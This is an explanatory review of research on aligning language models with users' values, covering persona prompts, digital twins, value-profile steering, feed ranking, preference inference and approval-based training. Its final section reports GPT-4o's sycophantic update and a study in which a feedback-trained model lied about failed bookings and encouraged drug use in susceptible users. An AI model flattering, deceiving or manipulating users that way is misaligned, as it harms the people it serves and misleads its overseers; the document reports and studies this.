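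Asking a model to answer as a person gives different results from asking it to predict what that person would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, political and social views. One prompt mentioned that the user came from a certain country, another asked the model to answer as a person from that country, and the third asked it to predict such a person's answer. The study tested four models in 13 combinations of language and country.

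The researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's answers towards those of the country's real respondents, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the model's ordinary answer in English.

| Model | User comes from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
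| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models and made no difference for Claude. The gains were modest. For GPT-5.4, it cut the average distance from the country's answers by about a fifth, from a starting point of 0.343. Gemini's figure is less certain because the model hedged or refused on about a fifth of the questions. The scoring may also favour prediction, since it compares the model's answer with the whole spread of answers in a country, and a typical answer comes closest.

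*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) points to a similar problem with role-play. Models could reliably match values to actions, but became less consistent when told to act out those values as a character. To forecast a user's choice, an assistant should therefore probably ask a model what the user will choose rather than tell it to pretend to be her. But Wedgwood and colleagues tested countries, so the change of wording has yet to be shown to help with individuals.

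### Why success with countries says little about individuals

A model can match a country's average answers without predicting how its inhabitants differ from one another. Suppose people in one country rate the importance of religion at 8 out of 10 on average, and people in another rate it at 3. A model that answered 8 for everyone in the first country and 3 for everyone in the second would match both averages but be badly wrong about an atheist in the first country. Errors in individual predictions can also cancel out in the average when some predictions are too high and others too low.

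Suchecki and Florès describe a study by C. Wang, which used the same European survey. Adding the country's name to the prompt raised the correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But the models' ability to predict individuals remained negligible, and it was no better on questions where they got the country averages right.

A group-level test of values has the same limitation. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, for example, or tradition, then had them fill in questionnaires about values and everyday behaviour. Each behaviour was correlated with broadly the same values as in studies of people. But the researchers scored the pattern of correlations, not their size. If every correlation among the models were twice the human one, the score would be perfect, even though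 the models' answers would greatly overstate how well values predict behaviour.

When Yehudai and colleagues gave the models only a completed values questionnaire, without naming the dominant value, the average agreement with human patterns fell from 0.59 to about 0.42. An assistant would normally have this kind of questionnaire to work from.

### Twins that vary too little and follow the profile too closely

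In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of twins given only demographic information than to those of the people they represented, which suggests that they largely reproduced stereotypes. The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

Richer information and a newer model can reduce this problem. Park and colleagues found that twins given only demographics matched a model with no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, but matched the person only 61 per cent of the time. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers matched that model 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time, though they still varied less than people did.

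Twins can also be too consistent with the profile they receive. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the facts and values in the prompt explained 19 per cent of the variance in people's real answers but about 70 per cent of the variance in the twins' answers. Personal values accounted for roughly a third of what was predictable in people's answers, compared with more than half for Gemini's twins and about 70 per cent for GPT-5-mini's. For instance, GPT-5-mini's answers about whether children should learn obedience depended mainly on how the person had rated following rules.

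Predicting the same choice for everyone with the same profile does not in itself make a forecast worse. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a certain profile would refuse a job. A forecaster who has only the profile should predict refusal for all 100, and will be right 60 times. The identical predictions do harm when someone takes them as evidence that the profile determines the choice. A regression formula also gives identical predictions for identical profiles, yet it predicted individuals better than the twins did. The twins' additional errors came from weighting the facts in the profile wrongly, such as giving too much weight to values and too little to country.

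Asking a twin the same question several times does not restore the missing variety. When Suchecki and Florès did this with GPT-5-mini, the variation between its answers was only 12 per cent as large as the variation among people that the profile could not explain. This small variation came from chance in the model, not from anything about the person. Repeating the question cannot supply circumstances that the record omits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also found that twins did better on subjects tied to stable attributes and values, and worse on those that depend on lived experience or details of a situation, as the job offer does.

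Training on people's real answers can teach a model how weakly a profile predicts what a person will answer. The probabilities from Sorensen and colleagues' trained model were close to the observed frequencies. For example, when the model gave an answer a 70 per cent chance, people chose it about 70 per cent of the time. But the benefits of such training may not extend to new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had trained on 170 social science experiments. Its predictions accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in how individuals differed from the average in those experiments, but only 0.7 per cent in 40 other experiments.

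## What changes when a model is given a person's value profile?

A value profile changes which considerations a model's advice emphasizes, and sometimes which option it recommends. The change is larger when the system picks out the few values relevant to the question instead of passing on the whole profile. Most of the evidence comes from other language models acting as judges, but human readers noticed a much smaller difference.

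The main study, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), aims to make the priorities in an answer match the user's own. Unlike work on digital twins, it explicitly does not aim to predict users' choices, so models' poor record at predicting individuals is not in itself an objection to its system.

### From a questionnaire to an answer

The system starts with a person's centred scores on the 57-item values questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had profiles of 959 Americans and chose 152 that differed from one another as much as possible, with eight for each of the nineteen values that could rank highest.

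For each question, a language model rates each value as central (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products. If no value is relevant, the user gets an ordinary answer.

In one of the study's test cases, a user is offered a funded, entirely self-directed six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. But the user also organizes medicine deliveries and lifts for three older neighbours, and feeds a sister's newborn twins late in the evening. The user strongly values achievement, self-direction and resources, moderately values dependability, and gives caring about average importance. The numbers in the table are invented to fit that description.

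| Value | User's centred score | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Self-direction in action | +1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | +0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Resources | +1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Caring | +0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Societal security | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The system therefore selects achievement and self-direction. It can then use them in three ways:

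- *Prompting* tells the model that the person strongly values these two things. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values that the person rates below average, here societal security, and tells the model to rank them lower.
- *Activation steering* changes the model's internal state while it writes. The researchers ran the model on pairs of answers, one expressing a value and one not, and worked out how its internal activity typically differed between them. Adding that difference to the model's activity pushes its answer towards the value.
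- *Adapters* are small sets of extra trained weights, one for each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained them on similar pairs, so that the answer expressing the value became more probable than the other.

The model advised staying at home when it had no information about the user or only demographics, but recommended the residency when it was given the profile in any form.

The example also shows that advice can match a user's top priorities and still mislead them about the harm that acting on those priorities could cause. This user cares at least somewhat about being dependable, and the dilemma is largely about dependability, but the prompt is limited to two values and leaves it out. The model's answer said that arrangements seemed to be in place for the neighbours, although the user had written that others would have to scramble and that some real harms could follow.

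Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited steering to two values because adding more weakened the effect of each and risked incoherent text. They also told the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences, which turns differences in emphasis into different recommendations. Instead of taking a side, an assistant advising the user about her job offer could ask who would look after her father.

### How closely the answers followed the profiles

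For the main test, Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired all 152 profiles with 132 dilemmas that language models had written to put two values in conflict. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave the advice. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and a third scored the answer's logic from 1 to 5.

The measure of success was the rank correlation between the order of the values in the user's profile and their order in the answer, counting only the values that the dilemma raises. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. These figures can't be compared with the correlations between values and behaviour, because those compare people with one another, while this measure compares values within one answer.

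| What the model received | Rank agreement with the profile | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

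Demographics made no difference, but selected values worked better than the full profile. Much of that advantage seems to come from telling the model which values to rank lower. Removing this part of the prompt in a smaller run reduced agreement from 0.36 to 0.30, about the level of the full profile. A model told only that someone values achievement may still give caring its usual weight.

The prompting methods ranked in the same order for two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With Qwen, prompting alone reached 0.54, and adapters raised this only to 0.59. A model that follows instructions well may therefore gain little from the more complicated methods.

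Logic scores fell as the answers followed the profile more closely, but the automatic judge may have exaggerated the decline. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, their average score fell from 4.10 with no profile to 3.88 with selected values and adapters, while the judge's average fell from 3.97 to 3.41.

In this study, 51 people also rated how strongly the answers emphasized particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Prompting with selected values raised the average rating for the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62, a gain of 0.19 points before rounding. Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the effect was mostly limited to the targeted values, but it was small. Even without a profile, readers had rated the targeted values 1.2 points higher than irrelevant ones, because the dilemmas already involved them.

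Readers did not rate the values in the adapter answers, which may differ more noticeably. The 0.52 figure therefore depends on the automatic rater, whose ratings correlated at 0.48 with readers' ratings on the answers both rated.

People often disagree about which values a text expresses, so there is no perfect standard for checking such a rater. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate posts from X for the nineteen values. Two people's rankings of the values in the same post correlated at only 0.20 on average. This measure is strict, because most values are absent from most posts and one small difference can reorder the rest. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

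Epstein and colleagues partly corrected for differences between people's judgements. A model trained on people's shared judgements agreed with individuals at 0.29, and adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised this to 0.33. An assistant might need a similar step, since advice that one reader finds caring may seem interfering to the user.

The participants judged answers to invented dilemmas, and no one received advice about their own decisions, so these results don't show whether value-matched advice helps people decide better. To test this directly, researchers could give people facing real choices either ordinary or value-matched advice, then ask them months later whether they had overlooked anything that mattered to them.

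Choices between conflicting values make up a small share of what people ask chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from real conversations and found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a clear conflict between values. They did not count conflicts that emerged later in a conversation or in other kinds of task.

### Why power and achievement came out lowest

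Agreement was generally weakest for people who put self-enhancement values first. The table compares five groups of people, grouped by the value they rated highest.

| Highest value | No profile | Full profile | Selected values and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

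Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training makes the model cautious and considerate by default, which conflicts with priorities such as dominance. The results from the model without a profile support this. Its answers partly suited people who cared most about nature, but the same answers had no useful relation to the priorities of people who cared most about power.

However, the full method raised agreement more for the two power values, resources (by 0.52) and dominance (by 0.45), than for caring (by 0.37). The power values ended lower mainly because they had started lower. Achievement is different, since it gained only 0.32. For dominance, the full profile made almost no difference, so a user who pasted her questionnaire results into a chatbot might see little change if power mattered most to her.

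### Social media feeds ranked by chosen values

Experiments on social media feeds are closer to ordinary use, because people can judge the effect on posts in their own feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked feeds on X using a similar multiplication. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the nineteen values, and each value had a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The system multiplied each score by its value's weight, added the results, and ranked posts from highest total to lowest.

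In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in the platform's order and one that started with posts expressing one of their top values from a questionnaire. They correctly identified the feed with more of that value 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right more often for caring (90 per cent) than for self-direction in action (62 per cent).

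In another experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognized their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for those who changed several. Combining values seems to make the result harder to recognize, which is a problem for any system that follows a whole profile.

Among the 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.39 on average. People's values are therefore related to what they want to see in a feed, but the two differ. For example, someone may value achievement highly but not want to read about other people's promotions. A system that set the sliders from the questionnaire would often get them wrong.

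Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people to recognize the re-ranked feeds but didn't ask which they preferred, and each person took part in only one session. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence on preferences in *Alexandria*. They built a browser extension that re-ranks people's X feeds as they browse, using a library of 78 values from six earlier lists. Many of the 12 people they interviewed liked having more control, and several noticed for the first time which values their feeds promoted. One saw a lot of political posts after the first re-ranking, worked out which settings might be responsible, and changed them.

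Ten of the 12 preferred the full library to a shorter list. They always tried the shorter list first, so practice may explain some of this preference, but a separate experiment with 257 people also suggests that specific options are useful. People who had only a short list containing "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50. Those with the full library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they could choose "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy" instead. People also tended to raise the weights for usefulness and wisdom and lower the weight for spam. These are closer to qualities of a post than to broad goals in life, so they better fit the task of choosing posts.

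People also need to update their settings over time. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a system for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reconsider their preferences while they watch. Over ten days, its users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to take the initiative. They wanted to see 49 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. Only 15 people took part, and they specified kinds of video, not broad values. It is a separate question whether a feed should follow people's stated preferences when these conflict with what they actually watch.

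### When a model's choices don't match its stated values

A value-conditioned system depends on its model turning a person's values into suitable advice. Several studies have found a value–action gap, a mismatch between the values a model endorses and the actions it selects.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic such as work or religion. In one task, the model stated whether it agreed with a value. In another, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For example, a model might disagree with social power when asked about work in India, but choose an action that expresses it, such as making decisions for a team and ensuring that everyone meets its deadlines.

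The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which averaged 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect. These look much worse than the conflict rates because they count only how well the two tasks match on "disagree" here. Models agreed with most values, so a few conflicts among the rarer disagreements lower the score a great deal.

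The direction of the conflicts also varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always erred by choosing an action that expressed a value it had rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly erred by not choosing an action that expressed a value it had endorsed. A correction that worked for one model could therefore make another worse.

*Knowing But Not Doing* compared ten models with 47 people, using dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. Questionnaire scores for the ten original values correlated with how often respondents chose actions expressing them at 0.32 on average for models and 0.41 for people. A person's actions can differ from her values for reasons such as having to pay rent, whereas a model's mismatch is between two pieces of text it produced in response to different prompts. Neither figure therefore measures how well a user's values predict her behaviour.

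The same study found that all ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between any two. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Switching to another model without giving it a value profile would therefore probably not get the user advice closer to her own priorities.

For personalization, the more relevant test is whether a model can act on a value that someone assigns to it. Four of the models correctly picked the action that best reflected a given value 89 per cent of the time on average. Their accuracy fell only slightly when they role-played a person who held the value, by at most 6.6 percentage points (for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement).

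Asking a model to reason first may not remove the mismatch. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found gaps between the values the models stated and the dialogue they wrote, even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. In the job-offer case, a system should therefore check that its final advice takes the user's father into account, even if its reasoning mentioned him.

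### Persuasion through value matching

Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is also likely to be more persuasive, although they did not test this. For example, a recruiter who ran the user's assistant could decide in advance that she should take the job, then have the assistant search her profile for the most persuasive argument, such as that the salary would pay for her father's care. An honest adviser might make the same point but would also mention the evenings she would miss.

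Evidence is mixed on whether personalization makes language models more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote political messages using up to nine facts about each person. On average, these messages were no more effective than a well-written generic message.

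The same survey concludes that personalization can help in some settings, particularly when a message closely matches a person's values, beliefs or personality. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system does this kind of matching, but few studies have tested it with language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used any personalization.

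In donation experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, perhaps because they seemed irrelevant. A persuader may therefore do worse with a mistaken profile than with none, and scores for single values are very noisy. The risk of error gives users some protection, but it also gives anyone who wants to influence them a reason to collect more data.

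Simulated users are a poor way to measure the danger. The survey describes a study in which simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants showed no significant change compared with those who used a chatbot without personalization. Digital twins tend to follow their profiles too closely, which could produce this kind of error.

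Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can remove the risk, because a system uses the same ability to give fitting advice and to persuade. They recommend that a system get users' consent, let them withdraw it, and tell them when it has tailored an answer to their values. If the assistant told the user that it had chosen its arguments to suit her profile, she could ask it for the best case on the other side.

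## What goes wrong when a system infers what people want from what they do?

A system that learns only from behaviour can predict what people do very well and still be wrong about what they want. The same act can come from a goal, a habit, a false belief or a lapse of self-control. Observing more behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right unless the system also assumes something about how people choose. Social media feeds and chatbots trained on users' approval are both examples of what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

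### The case for conduct

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a method known as revealed preference. One advantage is that people produce data on their behaviour all day without filling in a questionnaire, and online platforms have far more data on clicks and viewing than on survey answers. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

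Acting on a value can also require sacrifice. A person who turns down a promotion for her family's sake gives up more than someone who ticks a box to say that family comes first. Her decision also reflects circumstances that a value profile omits, such as her rent and her partner's unemployment. A record of similar acts often predicts the next one better than a value score does.

Three months of job applications usually reveal more about what a person wants than a click does, because a click takes almost no effort. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to a post because it angered them, or click on one to find out what it is about. An explicit "like" is better evidence that they value the post.

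When past behaviour predicts future behaviour well, it can also be easy to miss that the system is predicting what people do, not identifying what they want. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues observe that a recommender system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences. If people sometimes click mindlessly, predicting clicks more accurately won't, on its own, reveal what they prefer.

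### One act, several explanations

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. At least four explanations fit what the host has seen:

| What the guest wants | How the guest chooses | What happens when the bowl is full |
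|---|---|---|
| To eat crisps | Does what she wants | She eats them |
| To stop eating crisps | Gives in to whatever is within reach | She eats them |
| To eat healthily | Chooses sensibly, but wrongly believes the crisps are low in fat | She eats them |
| Nothing in particular | Eats out of habit while talking | She eats them |

A host who wants the guest to enjoy the evening needs to know which row describes the guest, because refilling the bowl pleases the guest in the first row and annoys the one in the second. The differences between the rows don't matter if the host only needs to know how many packets to buy.

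The same problem arises if the assistant in the job-offer example notices that its user has worked late most evenings this year. She may want a promotion, fear dismissal or keep underestimating how long her tasks will take. All three explanations predict that she will work late again tomorrow, but they call for different advice about a job with even longer hours.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

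Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, neither of which can be observed directly. The reward function scores how much the person wants each possible action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, which is what the person would do in every situation.

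Even an observer who can predict everything a person will ever do can't work out what the person wants. Behaviour alone can't rule out any set of wants, however strange, because each set can be paired with some planner (a procedure for choosing actions given those wants) that produces exactly the observed behaviour. The easiest such planner to construct ignores the wants and produces that behaviour regardless.

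Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The trouble is that some absurd explanations are very short:

- The person wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and never makes a mistake.
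- She wants to do anything except what she does, and fails every time.

A programmer who already had the policy could write any of these in a few more lines. A realistic account would take a longer program, because it would have to include the guest's wish to be healthy and her tendency to overeat when she is distracted and salty food is near. It would also have to specify how strong that weakness is and when it occurs.

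Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and their formal results assume a reasonable programming language. They also show that we can reverse both parts of the realistic account, so that the guest wants to be unhealthy and is systematically bad at achieving it. The reversed account makes the same predictions and is about equally simple, so we can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites by preferring the simpler account. This result holds even if the realistic account is short.

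Watching for longer does not by itself tell the host what the guest wants. If she asks him to move the bowl, her request is just more behaviour. It fits a guest who wants to stop eating crisps, but also one who enjoys both eating them and making such requests. People read it as a wish to stop because they assume that others usually ask for what they want, and that they judge better in advance than while eating.

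Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well, which observation alone can't supply. Machine learning researchers often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often and that their errors are random. Under this assumption, somebody who orders pasta nine times out of ten probably prefers pasta. The assumption fails when errors are systematic. If a guest eats more crisps than they want to at every party, the system will wrongly infer that they want to eat that many. Researchers can instead assume a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with the person's goals.

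The theorem therefore still allows a good deal of inference. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions of this kind. They also cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures, and that even one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. A developer who wants to learn users' goals from their behaviour has to choose some assumptions, and observing more behaviour can't show that those assumptions are right.

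### A feed for two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user of an online platform as having two selves, one impulsive and one thoughtful. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

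The model has four quantities. Each item is worth *v* on average while the user is still interested, and her time is worth *W* per item elsewhere. After each item she remains interested with probability *q*. The probability that an item hooks her impulsive self is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If she visits, the averages are:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

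The first term of each formula covers the items she wanted to see. The second covers the items she saw only because she was hooked, which take up her time and give her nothing. The table uses invented figures, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, so each wanted item adds 1 to her welfare and each unwanted item subtracts 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
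| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.85 | None, as she stays away | None | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The very moreish feed and the one that stays interesting for longer both produce sessions of eight items, but her welfare is 2 with the first and 8 with the second. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which feed it has built. If it keeps making the original feed more moreish, engagement rises until *p* reaches about 0.83, when she views ten items per visit and gains nothing overall. Any further increase makes her quit, with no earlier drop in engagement to warn the platform.

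The platform in the model fails even though its aim is to make users happy, because it treats time spent as a measure of happiness. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when nobody is hooked, for instance if a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have answered the question.

Engagement is a good guide under other conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing it gives users nearly the best possible outcome if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Some moreish content is also more enjoyable, so a feed without any isn't necessarily the best one.

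The model relies on the normative assumption that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones. That seems right for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it, but it is less obviously right for someone so devoted to her plans that she regrets every evening off.

### What audits of real feeds found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

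| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to the most recent ones. Its clearest failure was in politics, where users preferred the most recent tweets. The two-self model would predict this if reading angry political tweets makes people want to read more of them. But the effects on preference are small, and the overall one is positive, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking gave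 users a worse feed by their own standards.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement ranking. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could show them even less of what the other side thinks than an engagement ranking does.

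The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them selected by the engagement ranking, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without favouring the reader's own side more. That improvement depended on the researchers' judgement that hostility is undesirable, which didn't come from the users' ratings.

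### Quick choices and considered ones

If impulsive acts are the problem, a system should go wrong more often when it learns from quick choices than from considered ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction by studying people's bias towards their own group. They asked 981 people to choose films from recommendations, and randomly attached a name to each recommendation that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some people had five minutes and a fast countdown clock, and others had fifteen minutes and a slow one.

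In one study, participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among those with plenty of time, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the second ranked them about one place higher.

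A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The bias in their choices was small, at 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, and neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices was still more biased than the one trained on unhurried choices, but that is hard to interpret because the hurried choices themselves were slightly less biased.

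Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. One ranked friends' posts in the News Feed, which people scroll through quickly, and the other suggested new friends, whom people say they consider more carefully. Among 662 American users, the News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.2 places higher than other posts the user had rated equally. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions of 436 users. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the audit can't show that quick choices caused the bias.

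The most direct comparison of what people want with what they do comes from a group of 104 users. People of the user's own race had written about 45 per cent of the ten posts each user most wanted to see, 51 per cent of the first ten in the News Feed, and 60 per cent of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. A system that treated those reactions and comments as evidence of what users want would infer that they wanted more posts from people of their own race than they said they did. Some users may have hidden a preference they were ashamed of, but when the researchers asked 50 participants what the study was about, nobody mentioned race.

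Careful thought doesn't remove every bias of this kind. The Twitter users favoured their own political side even when they stated their preferences tweet by tweet. Milli and colleagues suggest that, on reflection, people may endorse a preference for political allies but wouldn't endorse one based on race or religion.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers also use people's reactions to train language models. After a model has learned to produce text, they usually train it further with a reward signal, a score for each answer, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signal can come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is more explicit than a click, but it still records how someone felt at that moment. The main worry is that the model will become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction.

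On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

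Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Users' approval had misled the company both in training the model and in deciding that it was ready. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

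OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect by training a small model on feedback from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who would reward it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to do this with them while giving the rest ordinary advice. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

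The experiments show that a model's average rating can look good while it harms a small minority of users. They don't show how often real users would reward bad behaviour, because the researchers built the simulated users to reward it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Standard training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction in 55 per cent of comparisons. The usual formula for learning rewards from comparisons gives the endorsement a reward that is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than the correction's.

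| Optimization pressure (β) | Share of answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

The figures are invented, and they assume that all endorsements earn one reward and all corrections another. If raters preferred the correction, the same process would make the model less sycophantic. Training on human approval therefore does harm only where people reward agreement they shouldn't, and findings from recent studies differ on how common that is.

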